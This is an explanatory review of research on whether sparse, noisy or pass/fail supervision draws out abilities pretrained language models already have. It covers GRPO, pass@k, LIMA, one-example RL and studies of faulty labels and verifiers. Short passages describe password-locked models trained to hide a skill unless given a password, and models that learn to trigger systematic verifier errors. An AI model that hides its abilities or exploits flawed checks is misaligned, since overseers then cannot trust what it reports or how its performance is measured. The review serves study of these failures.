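# Whether coarse or noisy supervision is enough to bring out abilities a pretrained model already has

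## Latent ability and the kinds of supervision that draw it out

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build it in two stages. During pretraining, the network processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to better predict each next token. Post-training, a far smaller stage, then turns this predictor into a system that answers questions, follows instructions or solves problems on request. Supervision is the feedback that steers post-training, and it can come from people, another model or a program.

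Post-training often improves a model's scores much more than the amount of feedback would suggest. One explanation is that the model learned the skill in pretraining and needed only a little feedback to start using it. If so, the practical question is how good that feedback must be, and whether a few examples, a faulty answer key or a bare pass/fail mark will do. This matters because expert judgement is expensive, and on some tasks even experts cannot judge the answers reliably.

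### Having a skill and showing it

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) starts from the point that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from helpfully following a user's instructions. Exam papers list one question after another, so a pretrained model given an exam question may well continue with a second question. Its failure to answer the first is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability to do so.

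*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. For translating single French words into English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it could not include a French–English dictionary. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a skill, because the right prompt may not have been found yet.

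A latent ability is a skill that a pretrained model has but does not reliably show when simply asked. Elicitation means getting a model to show a latent ability, by prompting or by further training. This is a little wider than Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, which leaves out skills that appear only after further training. The wider definition makes eliciting harder to distinguish from teaching, because enough further training can also teach a skill from scratch. The boundary then depends on how much the training had to supply.

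OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) made an early argument that post-training mostly "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. This is suggestive, but pretraining is so large that even 2% of it could be enough for a model to learn something new. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, offers stronger evidence. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, which seem too few to store a whole new skill, recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning.

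Behaviour before training does not settle the matter, because a latent ability and an absent one can produce the same score. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to measure the information that training puts in. Their procedure goes through the training examples in order and records, before each update, how improbable the model found the correct label (the negative logarithm of its probability). It adds up these losses and subtracts what the finished model would lose on the same number of fresh examples:

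excess description length = (sum of losses before each update) − n × (final loss per fresh example)

With random labels the result is about zero, however thoroughly the model memorises them, because they don't help with new cases. But if the model already holds eight equally likely interpretations of a task, a single example that fits only one of them removes all three bits of uncertainty. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both fair replies until an example shows which kind the user wants. Their learner is idealised and weighs hypotheses by the rules of probability, so the argument shows that one example can be enough, but not how often this is true of real networks. They also point out that the earliest gains in a training curve may come from learning the format of an answer, such as "The answer is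 X", and have little to do with the skill being tested.

### Scarce, noisy and coarse

Supervision can be poor in three ways. It is scarce when there are few training examples, as when a new cook watches the chef make a dish twice and then has to make it alone. It is noisy when labels or rewards are sometimes wrong, as when a pupil checks homework against an answer key with misprints. It is coarse when judgements have few grades, as when a driving examiner says "fail" without mentioning that the driver didn't check the mirrors.

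These faults are independent. The chef's two demonstrations may be perfect, and the examiner may never make a mistake. The faults also need different remedies. More demonstrations would help the cook. More homework would help the pupil if the misprints were random, but if the answer key always drops the minus sign, the pupil will learn to drop it too. The learner driver could eventually find the fault by taking the test many times and changing one habit at a time, which is slow but is roughly how reinforcement learning works.

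A finding about one kind of poor supervision does not carry over to the others. Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. A single good demonstration often restored most of the skill on tasks with long answers, but when the demonstrations were often wrong, the model fell short of its full performance however many it received.

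Many experiments combine scarcity, noise and coarseness in their supervision, so it helps to check which of these they vary. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained models on 8 to 2,048 problems and, in separate runs, corrupted a share of the labels. Some of these models had already been pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, so 8 problems added very little data by comparison. The reward was always 0 or 1, so the results are evidence about scarcity and noise, but not about whether finer grades would have helped.

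### Imitation, learned scores and checkable answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given answers by raising the probability it assigns to each token of the answer to a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. A written demonstration is rich feedback, since every token is a target. But someone has to be able to write it, and the model also learns the demonstrator's errors. The same procedure works when the target is only a label such as "true" or "false", and a weaker model can supply the labels.

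Reinforcement learning (RL) scores the model's own outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. People cannot read and score every output of a long training run, so developers often use a second model, called a reward model, that is trained on human preferences to score outputs. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors compare outputs on about 33,000 prompts, trained a reward model to predict which output a contractor would prefer, and then ran RL with its scores on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. People preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. However, the reward model is still an estimate of what the contractors wanted, and RL makes high-scoring outputs more likely whether or not the estimate is right.

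Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its score from a verifier, a program or model that accepts or rejects an output. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term. For school mathematics, its verifier extracts the final number and compares it with the answer key. For instructions with a checkable constraint, a small program tests whether the response meets it. The model earned 10 points for an accepted answer and none for a rejected one, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%, where there was little left to gain. Other verifiers run code against tests or use a language model to compare a response with a reference answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, stresses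 that all these verifiers make mistakes, at widely differing rates. For instance, a program that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2".

### How a pass/fail mark becomes a lesson

RLVR feedback is about as coarse as feedback can be: one mark for an answer that may run to thousands of tokens. To get a direction out of it, most RLVR systems compare several answers to the same question. The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO, trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average of the group. Each answer i with reward r_i receives an advantage:

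A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes four answers and one passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The passing answer's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing answer's advantage is (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

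| Answers that pass, out of four | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none |

The top and bottom rows matter most for latent ability. When all the rewards are the same, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. (The standard deviation is also zero, so practical versions add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even when the verifier is correct. To screen them out in advance, Rahman and colleagues sample 16 answers to each problem and keep the problem only if between 1 and 15 are correct. This kind of RLVR can therefore improve a model only if the model already succeeds occasionally.

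If all four answers in a group are wrong, the group should have no effect on training, but if the verifier mistakenly passes one, that wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.73. The advantage grows with group size, and a single pass among 16 gets +3.87. This happens because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. In the basic version of GRPO, every token of an answer also shares the same advantage, so a bad step in a passing solution is reinforced as much as the good ones.

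### Measuring what is there and how much comes out

A single try is a poor gauge of what a model can do. The standard alternative is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, with 164 hand-written problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each. To estimate the figure for one problem, they drew n = 200 samples, counted the c correct ones, and computed the chance that a random set of k contains at least one of those:

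pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct sample in 200 and k = 100, this gives 0.5. One of their sample problems had a success rate of just that order, 0.005 per try. The model can produce a solution, yet a group of 16 answers would contain one only about 8% of the time, and the other 92% of groups would give GRPO nothing to work with.

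High pass@k scores need careful interpretation because they measure performance when someone can pick out the correct answer, which is often the hard part. A further-trained version of Codex scored 77.5% when unit tests selected from 100 samples, but 44.5% using the sample to which the model assigned the highest probability. Guessing also inflates pass@k when there are few possible answers. Ten random guesses on a four-option question include the right one 94% of the time.

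The other measure is for experiments in which a weak model supervises a strong one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first train a small model on correct labels and have it label new examples. They then train a large model on those labels, and train another copy of the large model on correct labels to serve as a ceiling. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the part of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the weakly supervised model covers:

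PGR = (weakly supervised student − teacher) / (fully supervised student − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the fully supervised student 80% and the weakly supervised student 75%, the weakly supervised student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the other two, so PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the fully supervised student has a PGR of 1. Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show the size of the gap. Scores of 60%, 62% and 61.5% also give 0.75, but the weakly supervised student's gain over its teacher is then only 1.5 points, which might be chance.

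### Three views

Researchers hold three views on how good the feedback must be. Some think a little supervision is enough because eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it, as *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, argues. Others think the training signal must be accurate because RL strengthens whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers. Still others think the result depends on the pretrained model, so the same eight problems or the same faulty labels can produce lasting improvement in one model and only memorisation in another.

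## The case that a little supervision is enough

Supporters of this view argue that pretraining leaves a model able to behave in many different ways. Given a mathematics problem, it can answer as a careful student would or as a careless one would. Post-training then makes one of these behaviours the default. Selecting an existing behaviour takes far less information than teaching a new one, so a few examples, or labels that are often wrong, may be enough.

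### How much information a choice needs

The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose that a model can produce a million distinct behaviours and its developers want one of them. Singling out one item in a million takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20, bits, where a bit is the information in one reliable answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question. Suppose also that the developers have only yes/no labels that are right 70% of the time. The most that such a label can carry is

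1 + 0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3) ≈ 0.12 bits

A thousand of these labels carry up to 119 bits, about six times what the choice requires, so about 170 would be enough in principle. Labels that are right 90% of the time carry up to 0.53 bits each, so about 40 of them would be enough. On this count, better labels reduce the number needed but don't change which behaviour is selected. A larger repertoire doesn't require many more labels either, since picking one behaviour out of a billion takes only 30 bits.

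For this count to hold, the errors must be independent, because more labels cannot correct a mistake that the labeller always makes. The wanted behaviour must also be among the million, because no number of labels can select something that isn't there. The behaviours must also be easy to tell apart. If two of them differ on one question in a hundred, only about ten of the thousand labels help to choose between them, and those ten carry about 1.2 bits in total. Real training also extracts less information from each label than this ideal learner does.

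### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known version of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Under this hypothesis, a model gets nearly all its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, while alignment (here, post-training) teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

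To test this, they fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 prompts with good answers, without RL. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit fiction forum, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, which includes ties, and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. LIMA's answer was at least as good as Google Bard's in 58% of cases, and as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a copy of LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

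LIMA used a small set of carefully chosen examples. In a test with a smaller model trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, filtering the answers for quality and style raised the model's helpfulness score by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding more examples of the same kind did little to raise the score. The experiment therefore supports using few examples, but not using faulty ones.

Human preference may also have been a lenient test. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K word problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the prompt from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24% of the time, apparently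 because the LIMA copy wrote more like a chatbot.

Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting mistakes had largely stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept falling up to the full 7,500. The researchers called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that shallow changes to a model were enough for safety and removing toxic language, but left a gap on mathematics and TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy.

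Much of this disagreement is about how good the result has to be. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make that explicit. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program P that uses the model to reach a chosen score δ:

C(T at δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

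The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so they report the shortest programs they found. With a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, the open model Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% on GSM8K, whereas none of the pretrained models they tested scored above 29.6% unaided. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, and far longer programs hardly improved on that. The hypothesis describes the first large gain well, but its critics are right about the smaller gains after it.

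However, program length doesn't measure how much work it takes to find the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched using training data and many different settings, but counted only the length of the program they found. Similarly, a four-digit code is enough to open a lock, but someone who doesn't know it may need thousands of tries.

### Small updates from pass/fail rewards

RL seems to need even smaller changes than imitation does. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, point out that a pass/fail reward carries at most one bit per sampled answer. A demonstration contains much more information, but SFT trains the model to reproduce all of it, including wording unrelated to correctness. In RL, features that lead to passing answers keep earning reward, while irrelevant features average out.

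One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K while adjusting only 13 parameters (26 bytes). Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with RL and to 83% with SFT. The true gain may be smaller, because the paper also cites another team's evaluation in which the model scored 88.2% before this training. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many adjusted parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and all the tests were in mathematics. Although the update was tiny, the run used all 7,500 training problems.

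### Reinforcement learning on one example

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the training data to a single problem. To choose it, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on 1,209 problems and recorded its accuracy on each after every pass through the set. They then ranked the problems by how much that accuracy had varied.

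The top-ranked problem is to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The untrained model could nearly solve it already, since 57.8% of its attempts ended in 12.7, the correct value to one decimal place. The answer key listed 12.8, which the model gave 6.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues started again from the untrained model, filled each batch with 128 copies of this problem, and sampled eight answers to each copy.

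Training on a single problem raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 72.8%, and raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.0%. Training on a geometry problem ranked thirteenth gave 73.6% and 35.7%. Training on all 1,209 problems gave 73.6% and 35.9%, and training on a different set of 7,500 gave an average of 36.7%. A high ranking was not essential, since most of the problems tested, including some near the bottom, added about 30 points on MATH500. The clear exceptions were a problem with a wrong answer key, which added 18 points, and one that was too hard, which added 9.

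With the sail problem, other models gained less relative to what the full set gave them:

| Model | Untrained | One example | 1,209 examples | Share of the full-set gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 | 59% |

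Scores are percentages averaged over the six benchmarks. The two models specialised in mathematics come closest to the full-set result. Llama's share means little, because even the full set raised its score by only 2.3 points.

Test scores also kept rising after the model had mastered its one problem. Accuracy on the sail problem was close to 100% before step 100, yet the benchmark average rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. With the geometry problem, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Eventually the model's solutions to the sail problem turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with correct calculations, but its answers to the test problems stayed readable and accurate.

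This is surprising, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer passes. Wang and colleagues attribute it to an extra term in their training objective that rewards varied output, which makes the model still fail sometimes. When one answer in a group of eight fails, its advantage is about −2.65, so training pushes the model strongly away from that answer. They suggest that the mastered problem then acts as a check on the model's experiments with new ways of reasoning, but they have not tested this rigorously.

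Much of the improvement was in how the models formatted their answers. Rewarding any answer that the verifier could read, right or wrong, still brought the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 65.4% on MATH500. Rewarding correctness accounts for the other 7.4 points of its 36.8-point gain. Putting the sail problem and a model-written solution in the 7-billion-parameter model's prompt raised its score from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after RL.

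The starting scores are in dispute too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular RL papers, including this one, and argued that most understated how well the untrained models could do. Morris and colleagues quote 63.6% on MATH500 for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, which would cut its gain from 28 points to about 16. Chandak and colleagues also cite a study in which random rewards raised the same model's score by 21.4 points. These findings fit the idea that the model already had the ability, but they weaken the claim that the training example brought it out.

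The single label still had to be nearly right for the best results. With 12.7 or 12.8 as the label, the smaller model's best MATH500 score was between 73% and 75%. Its best score was 57.0% when the label was 4, a wrong answer it could learn to give, and 64.4% when the label was a huge number it never produced.

"One example" accurately describes the human input, since every reward was based on one problem and one answer. But training still took about two million scored attempts (1,024 per step for 2,000 steps), and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not save computation.

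### One problem, many subjects

In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether training on a single problem could also improve a model outside mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model without instruction tuning, for 140 steps on one problem at a time and tested it in subjects from physics to literature. Seven of the problems came from MATH, a standard collection of competition mathematics, and six were synthetic.

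The most successful problem, which Li and colleagues call Synthetic Prime, asks how many photons of violet light it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. Several strong language models wrote candidate problems and their answers, and another model identified the mathematical skills each one required. Li and colleagues then picked the candidate with the widest range of skills.

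| Training or prompting | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained, no example | 6.4% |
| Best single example in the prompt, no training | 19.4% |
| RL on the full MATH training set | 19.5% |
| RL on 1,389 selected MATH problems | 25.0% |
| RL on one MATH problem | 23.8–29.2% |
| RL on Synthetic Prime | 30.8% |

Models trained on the best single MATH problems scored higher than models trained on the full MATH set, by 14.5 points on the half of the subjects least similar to mathematics and by 7.7 points on the other half. Li and colleagues attribute this to broadly useful skills, such as converting units, and to the tendency of models trained on the larger sets to overfit to mathematics.

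But the untrained model scored only 5.1% in biology, below the 10% expected from guessing on ten-option questions. It was probably failing to give answers in a form the verifier could read. One example in the prompt raised biology to as much as 40.3% without any training. Some of the gain from RL therefore probably came from learning the answer format again, though 30.8% is well above anything prompting achieved.

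The answer key for Synthetic Prime also appears to be wrong. The key gives two photons, but by the problem's figures two photons supply 598.5 kilojoules per mole and the bonds require 600, so the answer should be three. As with the sail problem, the gain was large even though the key was slightly off.

### What the view predicts

If post-training only selects among behaviours a model already has, better labels should help less as models get stronger. A stronger model is more likely to already have the wanted behaviour, so even a weak signal should be enough for training to select it. Replacing labels that are 70% accurate with perfect ones would then reduce the number of labels needed but hardly change the final result.

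The evidence so far is indirect and mixed. Morris and colleagues found that larger Qwen models reached 95% of their best score with fewer adjusted parameters, as the view predicts. But Raghavendra and colleagues found that larger Llama models gained more from additional examples than smaller ones. The two results are compatible, since a large model may need only a small change to reach its best score, while more examples keep raising that score. Neither study varied the accuracy of the labels. A direct test would be to train models of several sizes on the same examples with different shares of wrong labels, and check whether the gap between clean and noisy training narrows as the models grow. The weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues come closer to this.

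## The case that the training signal must be accurate

On this view, the results in the previous section make poor feedback look safer than it is. Experiments that found little harm from rewarding wrong answers often used random errors, or "wrong" labels that were partly right. Errors in real feedback tend to occur where the model is also mistaken, and they become harder to spot as the model improves.

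### Why the same error rate can do different harm

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 problems correctly, and 30 of the 100 labels in its answer key are wrong. If the wrong labels are spread at random, about nine of them fall on problems the model gets wrong. The other 21 or so problems it gets wrong have correct labels it can learn from. But if all 30 wrong labels fall on the model's 30 failures and repeat its wrong answers, the model scores 100% in training and the key can't correct any of its mistakes.

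*SIMIT* (2026), a paper on self-improving vision-language models, draws the same distinction. Noise unrelated to the input leaves the best solution unchanged even at substantial rates, but noise concentrated on the model's own errors reinforces them. The second kind is a practical concern because having a model answer problems is a cheap way to label many of them, and similar models often make similar mistakes.

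In RL, a wrong label can also lead to a reward only if the model sometimes gives that wrong answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a label active. When a label is inactive, the model never produces it, so every answer in the group fails and the model learns nothing from that label under GRPO. Wang and colleagues' single-problem runs fit this account, since the wrong label that the model could learn to give did more damage than the one that was a huge number, which the model never produced.

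However, inactive labels can substantially reduce the gains from training, even though they should only waste effort. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and replaced some labels with inactive ones, which were strings the model was unlikely to write. Before this training, the model averaged 24.8% on six benchmarks. Training raised the average to 44.5% when 10% of the labels were inactive, but only to 36.1% when half were.

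### "Wrong" labels that were right

Zhu and Kang (2026) make the fullest case for accurate labels in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They re-examined a well-known result in which a model trained on entirely incorrect labels scored within 5 points of one trained on correct labels. Those incorrect labels were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checking program had marked wrong.

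Zhu and Kang read 20 of these "incorrect" labels and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the program failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form.

They then cleaned the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer it could find to each problem, and a program compared the supposedly wrong label with that list. GPT-5 rechecked the labels that still seemed wrong, in case the program had missed an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang checked 100 of its decisions by hand, added the mistakes they found to its instructions, and repeated the process. The last 100 decisions contained no errors, which puts the true error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. GPT-5 Pro could be wrong about a problem, but that would only remove a usable wrong label, not let a correct one back in.

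The cleaning removed about 2,500 correctly labeled problems, 16.4% of the set, and left 12,769 with wrong labels. Given how much Wang and colleagues achieved with one problem, 2,500 correct labels could easily teach a model something, even among five times as many wrong ones. This undermines the claim that models learn from purely wrong labels, but it is compatible with the idea that a modest number of correct labels can teach a model a lot.

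### Training on the cleaned set

Zhu and Kang used GRPO to train separate copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned wrong labels, on correct labels, and on random whole numbers. They trained another copy with a format-only reward, which accepted any answer in the required box. Two of the competition exams in their tests appeared after the model's last update, so the model could not have seen them in pretraining.

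The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC (the last two are American mathematics competitions) when trained on wrong labels instead of correct ones. Training on wrong labels also did no better than rewarding format alone, and did up to 5.6 points worse on some tests. The model had apparently learned little from the wrong labels beyond how to present an answer.

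Scores fell further as the share of wrong labels grew. The average drop across the benchmarks was 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and 9.8 points with 100%, and there was no threshold below which the errors were harmless. Longer training did not help. With correct labels, accuracy rose until about step 600, but with wrong labels it peaked at about step 200 and then fell.

The model also earned an average reward 149% higher with the wrong labels than with correct ones, because the wrong labels were answers it already tended to give. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which the model is rewarded for its existing mistakes, becomes more confident in them and explores less. On AIME, its average response shrank from 1,343 tokens to 932. With one attempt per problem it still beat the untrained model, but with several attempts its solve rate was up to 6.1 percentage points lower,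 so training on wrong labels had made it less likely to produce some correct solutions.

Training on random numbers as labels harmed the model more than training on its own wrong answers, and left it 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. This does not fit well with the idea that a model's own mistakes make the worst labels. A likely reason is that the model's wrong answers often follow from mostly sound working, so rewarding them also rewards some good habits. An answer that matches a random number usually does so by chance. Since GRPO gives rare passes the largest advantages, a few chance matches could move the model far in a useless direction.

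### Changing the algorithm or changing the labels

Several newer versions of GRPO should, in principle, cope better with errors. Zhu and Kang tested five of them on a dataset with 50% wrong labels. Some skip groups in which every answer gets the same reward, some change the limit on how far one update can move the model, and some correct known biases in the calculation. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct labels. Bridgewater AIA Labs, the investment firm's research group, with which Kang is affiliated, reports in its summary *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) that the five did no better than the format-only reward on AIME and AMC.

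One algorithm, PGFC, failed even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rate, which a developer would normally have to estimate. PGFC uses this rate to adjust rewards, but the adjustment assumes that errors are equally likely on every question. When errors are concentrated on the questions that the model gets wrong, the overall rate is not enough to identify which questions are affected.

Yang and colleagues had more success by changing the labels. They noticed that early in training, accuracy rises about as fast on problems with wrong labels as on problems with correct ones, because what the model learns from the correct labels carries over. Their method tracks the model's most common answer to each problem. If that answer's share has been rising and it has stayed the most common over time, it replaces the label. With half the labels inactive, this raised the benchmark average from 36.1%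 to 44.9%, about the level they reached with 10% noise. Over a range of noise levels, the average gain was 3.6 points for inactive labels and 3.9 for active ones.

This method helps when the answer key is faulty, but it supports the case for accuracy because it works by making the key more accurate. It also depends on the model's majority answer usually being right. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that models trained only on their own majority answers improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. Leaving out the wrong majority answers kept training stable, which suggests that they caused the deterioration.

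### Mistakes made by people

Deliberately wrong labels may not resemble the errors in ordinary datasets, so Zhu and Kang turned to text-to-SQL, the task of translating a plain-English question into a database query. Its training sets contain many human mistakes, partly because English questions are often ambiguous. The verifier compares the results of running the model's query and the reference query, so a faulty reference query leads it to reward the wrong result.

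They took 600 random examples from BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL dataset. One researcher proposed corrections and a second checked them, which led to changes in 372 examples, or 62%. They then trained five models separately on the original and corrected examples, and tested them on a different set that another group had corrected. Models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. PGFC did not reliably help here either.

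This is stronger evidence than the mathematics runs are, because people had actually made the errors and the models had between 32 and 685 billion parameters. It also shows directly how much correcting labels can help, since 600 careful reviews were enough to produce the difference.

### Whether more computing makes up for a noisy verifier

Theory predicts that random verifier errors only slow learning down, in which case a developer could compensate by using more compute. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. Each time the verifier judged an answer, they flipped its verdict with a fixed probability. They varied the false-positive and false-negative rates separately from 0% to 50% and had the model write 8, 16 or 32 answers per problem, which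 gave 108 combinations for each model.

More answers per problem helped at every noise level, but did not remove the gap between clean and noisy verifiers. To summarise the results for the larger model, Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted a formula for final accuracy, where x is the false-positive rate, p the false-negative rate and r the number of answers per problem:

accuracy = 0.508 + 0.565x + 0.577p − 0.936x² − 1.052p² − 1.978xp + 0.0344 log₂ r

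When the two error rates are equal, the formula gives these values:

| False-positive and false-negative rate | 8 answers per problem | 32 answers per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 68% |
| 10% | 69% | 75% |
| 30% | 60% | 67% |
| 40% | 43% | 50% |
| 50% | 19% | 26% |

Four times as many answers add about 7 points, far too little to offset the loss when 40% of verdicts are wrong. But the formula cannot show whether more compute narrows the gap, because each doubling of r adds the same amount at every noise level. The formula also predicts that a verifier with 10% errors trains a better model than a perfect verifier does, probably because it fits a simple curve to accuracy that stays fairly flat at first and then drops steeply. Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that false negatives do more harm than false positives, but the formula treats the two almost alike.

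Extra computing helped more in another set of runs. With 30% errors of both kinds, the larger model did better with 64 answers per problem than with a perfect verifier and 4 answers. A developer can therefore make up for a noisy verifier by using 16 times as many answers, though a perfect verifier would make better use of the same computing. Each combination was run only once, for a single pass through the data. Mitsuhashi and colleagues say that rewards had levelled off by then, but they also found that noisy runs took considerably more steps to reach their final accuracy.

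These errors were random, so the model could not learn to cause them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies systematic errors, which a model may learn to trigger or avoid during training. With systematic errors, more compute could make things worse by giving the model more chances to find them.

### A verifier that falls behind

With an answer key, a verifier can check a strong model's final number as easily as a weak model's. But many tasks have no answer key, so the verifier has to judge the solution itself. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this with 15 language models in *Variation in Verification*. Each model solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and judged the solutions of all 15 without seeing the correct answers.

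Wrong solutions from stronger models were much harder to catch. As a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems on which every model had given at least one wrong answer, so the difference did not arise from the stronger model failing only on harder problems.

Weak models often contradicted themselves, made basic arithmetic errors or never stated a final answer. Strong models were more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the result looked like a good solution.

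A verifier's usefulness for training depends on how much more often it accepts correct solutions than wrong ones. If it accepts every correct solution and rejects 68% of wrong ones, correct solutions earn 0.68 more reward on average. If it rejects only 17% of wrong ones, the difference falls to 0.17. A verifier that passed its checks at the start of training could therefore provide little guidance by the end.

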